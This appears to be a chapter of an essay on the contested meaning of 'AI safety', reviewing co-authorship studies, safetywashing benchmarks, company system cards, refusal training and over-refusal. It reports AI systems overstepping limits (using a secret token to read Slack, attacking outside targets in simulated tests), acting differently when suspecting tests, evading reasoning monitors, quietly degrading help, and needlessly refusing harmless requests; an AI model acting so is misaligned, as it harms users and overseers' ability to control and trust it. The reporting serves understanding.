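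Defenders of the definition can reply that the public can't usefully debate who should control AI systems until someone is able to control them. A parliament that bans AI-assisted surveillance, for example, needs AI systems that will comply with the ban. On this view, AI safety researchers develop the means of control and political institutions decide who holds them, a division similar to the one Starr proposed for nuclear power.

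This is a reasonable division of labour, but it takes away one of the definition's main attractions for some critics of dilution, who want to separate AI safety from political disputes. Focusing on controllability avoids disputes about which jokes or pictures are harmful, but raises a larger one about power. Research that makes AI systems more obedient strengthens whoever gives the orders, whether that is a hospital, an army or a bank that refuses to lend to certain neighbourhoods. People who distrust those institutions have reason to object when researchers call the work "safety" without saying whose safety they mean.

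## What studies of research papers and benchmarks show

People who complain about dilution assume that bias and catastrophic risk have become mixed together under one name. Committee reports and summit declarations do mix them, but researchers may not. Anyone can check this by looking at who publishes papers together and on what topics.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. Two specialise in ethics: AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The twelfth covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

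The researchers first kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The safety list included "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", and the ethics list included "algorithmic bias", "data privacy" and "deepfakes". In a trial on 225 hand-sorted papers, the keywords let through too many irrelevant ones, so the researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers and discard those that were not mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

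The keywords also determined which field a paper belonged to. A paper's score was the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were about safety, so one that mentioned gender bias, algorithmic fairness and interpretability would score one third and count as mixed. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) mixed. Authors were classified in the same way, based on all their papers.

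Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. In this network of 4,564 people, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. If two groups of equal size paired off at random, the figure would be about 50%. Safety authors worked with other safety authors in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics authors with other ethics authors in 68.2% of theirs.

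The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because each collaboration between safety and ethics counts against both fields but only once in the total. For example, if there were 1,000 collaborations within safety, 773 within ethics and 360 across the two, the within-field share would be 73.5% for safety (1,000 out of 1,360), 68.2% for ethics (773 out of 1,133) and 83.1% overall (1,773 out of 2,133).

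These invented counts reproduce all three published figures without including anyone with a mixed record, but 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network (51%) had one. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned these people to whichever side they leaned towards, or left them out. Either way, the headline figure makes the division look cleaner than it is. But the 51% exaggerates how many people work on both sides, because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". A fairness researcher with ten papers could be counted as mixed after using one of those words once.

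The measure is also partly circular. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count toward both of their labels, so collaborating makes them more likely to get the same label. If each has only two papers, the shared one may be half the evidence about their field. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics do seem to prefer collaborating within their own field, but the preference is probably weaker than one would infer from the 83.1% figure.

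### The 46 people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also studied how co-authorship connects the two fields. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Carla, a path of two links runs from Ana to Carla. They found the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors and checked which people were on them. The 1% of authors with the most links, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these paths. Roytburg and Miller conclude that communication between the fields depends on a small elite and would be easy to break.

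Well-connected people lie on many shortest paths in any network, however, so the 58.0% means little on its own. Roytburg and Miller made two comparisons. In one, they kept the network unchanged and randomly assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels a thousand times. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed who was linked to whom.

| | Paths through the top 1% of authors | Paths through the top 5% |
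|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same network, random labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Rewired network | 38.3% | 77.0% |

With random labels there is no safety field and no ethics field, and the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. The difference of about five percentage points is larger than chance would produce, but it is all that the division between the fields adds. Most of the concentration comes from the way AI researchers collaborate in general, in large groups around a few prolific people. (The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table behind the claim counts authors.)

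The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both comparison networks. Removing 50 authors left the share at 13.2%, compared with 14.1% when the labels were random.

Their figures on distance are more informative. Within five links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, so the fields are further apart than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five links, against 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, so ethics authors were slightly further from one another than from safety authors. That fits a fairly close-knit safety group beside a looser collection of ethics researchers better than it fits two widely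 separated camps.

The definition of safety also matters. Roytburg and Miller told the language model that safety concerns the technical challenges of making advanced systems robust and reliable, and that ethics concerns the societal, moral and philosophical implications of AI. Their example of a safety paper described a new way to make language models produce less harmful content, which the NAIAC attendee might have called content moderation. The labels therefore separate technical from social research at least as much as they separate work on extinction from work on bias, and engineers can be expected to write papers mostly with other engineers.

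Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. Many people who fear extinction publish almost nothing but preprints. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they built a separate intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which a study of conference papers would mostly miss. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work, since an ethics researcher may learn a great deal from safety papers without ever meeting their authors.

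### Two versions of the safety literature

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined what safety papers are about, leaving ethics aside at first. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed the references of 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline of failures. This gave them 2,783 candidates. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use.

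They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, they were:

- noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data
- lack of monitoring, including models nobody can interpret
- misspecified systems, built to the wrong requirements
- lack of control, where a system pursues goals its designers did not intend
- unsafe exploration
- adversarial attacks, meaning inputs that someone has designed to fool a model
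- conditions that change over time
- "undesirable behavior", such as agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction

The few papers that directly discussed extinction were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary technological safety, and that people are wrong to associate it mainly with existential risk.

Their search made this result likely. The word "robust" would bring in an engineer's paper on making a classifier robust to mislabelled photographs, even if the engineer never thought of it as work on AI safety. They also acknowledge leaving out the online forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. The review is good evidence that a large engineering literature exists and that most of it has nothing to do with superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence of what people who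 use the phrase "AI safety" mean by it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study also doesn't help those who want bias included. None of its eight types is bias or discrimination, though the closing discussion mentions embedded biases. Like Fearnley and Habli's engineering definition, the literature they found covers every kind of malfunction but hardly any social injustice. However, they did not search for words such as "fair", so the absence of bias from their types proves little.

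Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined this in web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

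Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models to make them safer. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund. This money expanded the community and its influence before his exchange went bankrupt. They report that the community survived the collapse, and that its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

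The two studies can both be right because one defined AI safety by words in published papers and the other by membership in a community. The first definition covers a paper on mislabelled photographs, and the second covers a forum post on AI takeover. When Yudkowsky says that other people are taking over his term, he is talking about the community, while people who call the field broad can point to the published papers. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth, so they cannot say whether the AI safety and AI ethics communities were merging. They describe how the AI safety community holds together, but not how much AI safety research it produces.

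### Bias methods missing from safety papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) directly compares AI ethics and AI safety research, using 3,550 papers up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of AIES and FAccT. The 1,780 safety papers are the earlier 383 plus others from company laboratories, institutes and individual researchers, including many of the preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out.

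One of the two authors labelled every paper from its title and abstract, with up to three risks and up to three remedies. The ethics papers dealt mostly with discrimination. Only they took much interest in working conditions, environmental costs and people's ability to challenge an automated decision. Ethics researchers also often involved the affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never did. Only the safety papers dealt with tampering with rewards, systems that improve themselves, and reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. They included no methods for understanding or reducing bias.

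That last finding bears on the complaint about dilution, because as late as July 2025, more than a year after Albergotti's article, work on bias had not visibly entered the research that safety laboratories and institutes published. The finding is also partly circular, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not focus on AI safety, which might have ruled out a paper on bias from one of the same laboratories.

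They also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study: models that nobody can explain, poorly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, changing conditions and malicious use. The two fields often study these risks for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people, such as the applicants whom the bank's model turned down, can hold someone responsible after a system fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. But the two groups share some tools. Ethics researchers have used autoencoders to find bias in a model's internal representations, and safety researchers have used them to find concepts such as deception.

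Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also converted each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning and compared the two fields year by year. Safety and ethics papers grew more alike, mainly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to measuring the widening that critics describe. It is weak evidence, since the numbers reflect wording rather than aims, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that writers who use generative AI may be starting to sound the same.

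### Whether the separation does harm

Roytburg and Miller think the separation is damaging policy. Their examples are the International AI Safety Report, which they say concentrates on technical control and largely neglects bias, and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which covers fairness but not long-term catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that researchers in one field will reinvent what the other already knows. Both fears are reasonable, but neither pair of researchers tested whether documents become more balanced, or discoveries quicker, when people from the two fields work together. The two documents may differ just because their sponsors asked for different things.

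Critics of dilution have no better evidence for the opposite fear. If bias researchers and safety researchers rarely write papers together, the shared name cannot have confused the research much. It could still have led to money, jobs or ministers' attention going to the wrong people, but co-authorship data do not measure these.

Comparing papers that combine the two fields with papers that don't would not show whether combining them helps, because people who write across fields are unusually well connected and their work might do well anyway. A change that researchers did not choose would give better evidence. If a funder required joint teams for a randomly chosen set of grants, one could compare how many harmful behaviours the joint teams and the other teams found and fixed. Merged conferences are a rougher test. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to bring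 the two fields together, but Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks.

### Testing the tests

Research can also be classified by what its measurements respond to. Companies and researchers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models. If the score goes up whenever someone trains a bigger model, a company can report progress on safety without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this happens. Many of them work at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so they had no obvious reason to favour research on bias.

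Their method has four steps:

1. They ran a set of language models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. The results form a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
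3. They found the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *wⱼ* is the weight of test *j*, the capabilities score of model *i* is Σⱼ *Bᵢⱼwⱼ*. For the 26 chat models, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation across all twelve tests. It ranged from −7.56 for one very small model to 4.85 for a large one.
4. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, with the scale turned so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the ranking on safety matched the ranking on capabilities.

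The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. With five models, this is 1 − Σ*d*²/20.

Here are five invented models and three invented safety tests. The weapons test gives the percentage of questions about making weapons that a model gets wrong.

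| Model | Capabilities score | Helpfulness | Fair lending | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40 | 71 | 74 |
| B | −1 | 55 | 64 | 70 |
| C | 0 | 52 | 80 | 55 |
| D | 1 | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| E | 3 | 81 | 75 | 48 |

From A to E, the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on helpfulness. Only B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On fair lending they rank 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, so Σ*d*² is 18 and the correlation is 0.1. On weapons they rank 5, 4, 2, 3, 1, so Σ*d*² is 38 and the correlation is −0.9. A company that replaced model C with model E could advertise a large gain in helpfulness that came entirely from the new model being more capable. The new model would rank one place lower on fair lending and would know more about weapons.

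Ren and colleagues found that ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, so a "safety" benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They classed correlations below 0.4 as low.

### Where bias and alignment fall

| Area | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | 0.621 and 0.787 |
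| Overseeing systems that outperform people | 0.777 and 0.888 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Knowing moral norms | 0.822 |
| Behaving morally in text-based games | −0.499 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.668 |
| Bias (the three main tests) | −0.373, 0.285 and 0.332 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals) | −0.428 to −0.284 |
| Not knowing how to make weapons or mount cyberattacks | −0.875 to −0.811 |

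Scores on the bias tests did not closely track capabilities. One of these tests, Discrim-Eval, has a model make decisions such as approving a loan and compares the answers for people of different ages, genders and races. Scores on the two alignment tests did track capabilities, because both tests give higher scores to answers that people prefer, and people prefer answers from smarter models. A laboratory that scaled up its model would therefore have improved its "alignment" scores without trying, but its progress on bias would have been much less certain.

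In these tests, alignment scores rose on their own more than bias scores did as models became more capable, so the broad definition isn't what lets companies claim unearned credit through safetywashing. The result also counts against the argument that bias needs no special effort because smarter models will understand racism and stop. Ren and colleagues list both that argument and the charge that work on bias is a political Trojan horse among the "dubious intuitive arguments" they wanted to replace with measurements.

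With 26 models, a rank correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the gap between 0.332 for Discrim-Eval and 0.621 for the weaker alignment test could partly be due to chance. The models also come in families, so the effective sample is smaller than 26. They date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring again as training methods change.

Scores on two other bias tests correlated closely with capabilities, at 0.756 and 0.768. One of these tests asks questions whose context makes the right answer clear, so it mostly measures reading comprehension. Its creators included it only as a comparison for the harder version, but developers including Google DeepMind have reported scores on it as safety results.

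The conclusion about alignment also depends on which tests count as alignment tests. Many alignment researchers care less about whether users like an answer than about whether a model flatters them, seeks power or deceives. Ren and colleagues classified tests of these behaviours under "machine ethics". Within that category, more capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge but worse on the tests of behaviour.

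The choice of formula can matter just as much. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term, *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score but 0.201 with calibration error alone, though both are called measures of calibration.

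### Separability as a definition

Based on these results, Ren and colleagues define AI safety for machine learning research as a set of clear research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Neither side of the dispute over dilution would choose exactly this definition. It includes resistance to jailbreaks. It also includes fairness in loan decisions, which Yudkowsky wanted to call something else, but excludes alignment as laboratories usually measured it. Ren and colleagues could not test a definition centred on interpretability in this way, because interpretability had no established benchmark.

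However, separability from capabilities is not enough to define AI safety. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would be separable from capabilities, and so would one that counted how often a model's answers rhymed. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark good. Someone still has to decide which separable properties matter, and that brings back the dispute over whether unfair refusals belong in the same field as pathogen risks.

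The rule also leaves out some things that plainly keep people safe. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians more reliably will kill fewer of them, yet the improvement may come entirely from a more capable vision system. Ren and colleagues would answer that such problems get better anyway as models grow, and that safety researchers should work on those that will not. This is sensible advice about where to add researchers, but it makes the field's boundary depend on what larger models happen to fix, so a subject could leave the field one year and return the next. Such a rule, updated often, would be easier to use for funding decisions than for writing laws.

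Some researchers prefer to keep existing benchmarks and compare different methods on the same model, so that any gain comes from the method and not from extra capability. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers stop following such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on recognizing blurred and damaged images used measures that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later researchers gradually returned to raw scores.

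Part of the pressure comes from the label itself. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which research counts as safety because a famous safety team published it. They also say that researchers may frame ordinary work as safety to please grantmakers, which a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted in 2017. Ren and colleagues did not count how often either practice occurs, but both can happen even if the definition of safety excludes bias. For example, a team can relabel work on mathematical reasoning as work on overseeing superhuman systems, a topic closely tied to the original fear of extinction.

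## How AI companies use the word "safety"

Relabelling can also happen in what companies tell the public about their products. The fullest accounts are system cards, which companies publish with new models to describe their testing. Each company picks its own tests and reports its own results, so a system card is weak evidence that a model is safe, but it is much better evidence of what the company thinks "safety" includes.

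### What two system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 starts with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The card then covers cyberattacks. Under "Safeguards and harmlessness", Anthropic reports how the model handles requests about illegal drugs, surveillance and covert influence campaigns, and how it performs on child safety, mental health, bias, elections and politics. The "Agentic safety" section covers the model when it writes code or operates a computer.

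OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a "Safety Overview" of seven points. One is that Astra is the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The others cover jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring of agents, how well monitors can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, its behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and difficult conversations, including with users under 18. Later chapters cover medical advice and false statements.

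| Subject | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Ability to help make chemical and biological weapons | Resistance to jailbreaks on biological topics | The public |
| Cyberattacks | Attack skills and safeguards | Attack skills and safeguards | Third parties and the public |
| Alignment | Risk of catastrophic misalignment | Respect for restrictions, honesty about its own work | Users, third parties and, in the worst case, everyone |
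| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Users and the owners of their data |
| Crime and abuse | Drugs, surveillance, influence campaigns | Violence, fraud | Third parties |
| Child protection | Child safety | Stricter rules for users under 18 | Children |
| Mental health | Yes | Self-harm, emotional reliance | Users |
| Bias | Bias, political even-handedness | Hateful requests that include images | The people described, voters |

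The last column is a judgement, and most rows could have more than one answer. Work on nearly every topic in the table also protects the company's reputation, but in no case is that its only benefit. Political even-handedness comes closest to being only about reputation, because a chatbot with a visible slant brings angry headlines, but that slant could also influence many voters. We therefore can't tell from a list of topics whether a company is passing off public relations as safety.

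Some safeguards protect the business more directly. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) says the model's safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model. In a distillation attack, a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic now makes this harder by stopping developers with new accounts from editing earlier parts of Claude's context. There is a safety argument for this, since a copy would lack Anthropic's restrictions. But Anthropic would want to prevent copying even if the model were harmless.

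The two motives were harder to separate in June 2026. According to a passage quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said Anthropic was limiting Claude's help with developing frontier language models because recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic added that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. Unlike the safeguards for cyberattacks and biology, this limit would be invisible to the user. If AI safety is defined mainly by controllability, it is unclear whether the limit counts as safety, because Claude would be obeying Anthropic while quietly giving its user worse help.

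Anthropic also uses the word more narrowly when it addresses customers. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists improvements to the model, and the paragraph headed "Safety" covers an automated audit of the model's behaviour, actions that are hard to reverse, staying within set boundaries, and prompt injection. It leaves out bias, child protection and weapons, which are all in the card that Anthropic published the same day. The narrower list is close to a definition of safety based on controllability, and it also matches what a business would want from an agent that handles its files.

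In OpenAI's card, even alignment is mostly about everyday failures. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff, and a monitoring model graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misconduct a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

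Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen it only in false alarms and staged tests. Yudkowsky's fear would be at the top of this scale, and an agent that reads the wrong messages would be one step below. OpenAI says such behaviour is usually minor but has occasionally been much more severe, as when earlier models broke into Hugging Face. For this kind of harm, at least, studying small failures is a sensible way to learn about large ones.

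### How refusals came to serve several purposes

To teach a language model to refuse certain requests, a developer first collects examples of them. Human raters, or another model working from written rules, compare possible answers and mark the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these judgements and adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The procedure is the same whether a bad answer would endanger a stranger, upset the user or embarrass the company.

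*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into giving harmful answers and to pick the more harmful of two. They mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. An insult and a burglary tip could lower the same score, so the training data took on a broad meaning of safety that no one had to define.

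A refusal is also convenient because the same sentence can answer a request for poison, a racist joke or a question that might lead to a lawsuit. It works less well when someone mentions suicide, since a curt refusal could make things worse. For such conversations, OpenAI tests whether Astra notices the signs and de-escalates. OpenAI has also moved away from training plain refusals. Since GPT-5, in 2025, it has trained models to give what it calls safe completions, judging the answer instead of the request. For example, a model might explain how a poison affects the body but not how to make it.

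In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that the different uses of refusal had a common basis inside the models. They calculated the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, which gave them a direction in the model's activations. When they removed that direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This is a good reason for the same engineers to work on several harms, because someone who disables refusal to get insults may also get instructions for a weapon.

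### Needless refusals

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that use similar words. *XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tested for this with 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, running with its default instructions, refused 38% of them outright. Röttger and colleagues suspected that such refusals came from models relying too heavily on particular words.

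Companies have since reported much lower rates. In Anthropic's tests of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests". OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings. Each company used its own prompts, so the results are not comparable with one another or with those from XSTest.

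Besides training the model, companies run classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and answers, and these also make mistakes. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose what it called a "temporarily wider safety margin" against cyber jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified security professionals wider access to the new one. Biologists whose research the safeguards obstruct can apply to a similar programme. Ordinary users may now meet few needless refusals while people in these professions still meet many.

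Suppose a model receives a million questions about computer security, and 1,000 come from criminals. A classifier that catches 99% of the criminals' questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 990 questions from criminals and 49,950 from honest users, so about 98% of the blocked questions come from honest users. A company might accept this if the criminals could shut down hospitals, but it would be unreasonable if the only harm prevented were rude jokes. The same classifier could handle both subjects, but someone has to set its threshold for each according to how bad the harm is.

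Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent also show the tradeoff. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

### Google's diverse pictures

The Gemini pictures that Albergotti mentioned resulted from an attempt to prevent a known kind of bias. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a 23 February 2024 post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and pictures of real people, and to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

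Raghavan said the tuning did not allow for requests where showing a range of people made no sense, so users who asked for German soldiers in 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. He said the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong". Google had already stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after the feature's launch, and did not begin to allow them again until that August.

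The first of these mistakes resembles an example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, except that here the damage was to historical accuracy. Anyone who counts offence and false pictures of the past as harms can therefore call the episode a safety failure. Solana's complaint was that the subject had nothing to do with safety, which would have applied even if Gemini had drawn everyone correctly. The two judgements are compatible, since the first concerns how the system failed and the second how much was at stake.

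Under a definition of safety based on controllability, whether Gemini was unsafe in this case depends on whose instructions should come first. It did roughly what Google had tuned it to do, and in doing so overrode what its users had asked for.

The episode is poor evidence that work on diversity took effort away from reducing catastrophic risk, though Google's good intentions do not show that its priorities were right. Raghavan's explanation suggests that Google did not test a new product adequately. A company that cared only about accurate pictures could have made the same kind of mistake.

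### "Safety theater"

*Public facing censorship is safety theater* warned that visible refusals damage the reputation of the AI safety field. A user who asked for a Viking and got a lecture would have taken "safety" to mean that lecture. Ordinary users would hardly ever trigger a safeguard against bioweapons, so they would judge the field by its least important work.

This mechanism is plausible, and it should have weakened if needless refusals fell from more than a third of XSTest's questions to a fraction of a percent on Anthropic's tests. But those figures come from different tests and models, and a bad reputation can persist after needless refusals become rare.

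In 2026, contrary to the post's other claim, companies do release models they believe dangerous, and they rely on safeguards to contain them. OpenAI put Astra on sale after classing it as a Critical cyber risk. Anthropic released one model in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the extra safeguards that keep Fable, the general version, from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If these safeguards are only for show, the companies are selling models they consider dangerous with nothing to stop their misuse.

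In a September 2026 post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and investigators who look for abuse afterwards would have to catch the other 8.5%. The tests may overstate the improvement because, according to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models.

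### Nuclear safety and trust and safety

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped lead its team on controlling superhuman AI until he left in May 2024. The next month he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and told Bloomberg that the "safe" in its name meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". He wanted to build safety into the system through engineering breakthroughs instead of adding guardrails afterwards.

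The contrast is memorable because it combines how severe a harm is with how it is prevented. A meltdown is far worse than an abusive message, and a reactor's designers prevent it in advance, while moderators usually deal with abuse after it happens. But some guardrails address severe harms too. The ones that keep Fable from helping with biological weapons exist to prevent deaths on a large scale.

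Nuclear engineers also use the word "safety" more broadly than Sutskever's contrast implies. Nuclear safety includes the small radiation doses that workers receive on ordinary days. The industry uses other words for deliberate acts: "security" for theft and sabotage, and "safeguards" for keeping governments from diverting material to weapons. If the AI field used these words the same way, a terrorist's use of a chatbot would be a security problem. An escaped AI system and a robot that breaks a vase would both remain safety problems, though of very different severity.

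Sutskever's business plan also made it easy for him to separate safety from trust and safety work. His company intended to release nothing before superintelligence, so it had no customers whom a chatbot could insult, mislead or make dependent. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to do trust and safety work, whatever it calls that work.

### Whether one label makes sense

The practical case for a common label is that the same staff and tools deal with many harms. OpenAI describes its safety approach as layers of trained refusals, classifiers and searches for past abuse. Its fixed jailbreak test mixes prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, because the tricks that get past a refusal work on more than one subject. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so success on them suggests that Astra's resistance extends beyond the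 attacks it was trained on. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al.) also suggests that refusal works in a similar way across subjects.

This is a strong argument for one department, but it covers only part of what companies call safety. Refusal training addresses what users ask for and does little to stop a model from doing harm nobody requested. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When its instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI uses separate training and monitoring for this problem. The institute warned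 that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently in a real setting.

Sharing tools doesn't require a single safety verdict either, and a single verdict would hide differences reported in the cards. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at resisting jailbreaks and respecting restrictions, but monitors were less able to detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes do so. Someone worried about a rude chatbot could reasonably call Astra safer than its predecessor, but someone worried about hidden goals might disagree, because a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better is harder to judge.

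Both companies avoid this problem in their detailed documents, where they set separate thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons and report problems separately. Readers can then sort the results as they like, which they can't do with an advertisement that says only "safer". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz split his discussion of an earlier Anthropic card over several days, without needing Anthropic to rename anything. He covered "mundane alignment" on one day and "the kinds of safety I think matter most" on the next, by which he meant sabotage, deception and catastrophic risks.

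System cards also provide little evidence on the strongest version of the complaint, that the broad label lets minor work take staff and computing power from catastrophic risk. The length of a chapter can be a poor guide to the resources behind it, so only budgets would settle the question. The best-known complaint from inside a company was about commercial products rather than minor safety work. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superhuman AI team with Sutskever and resigned the same week as him, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, and he listed security, monitoring, robustness, alignment and the effects on society among the subjects that needed it.

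## What surveys and experiments show about the public

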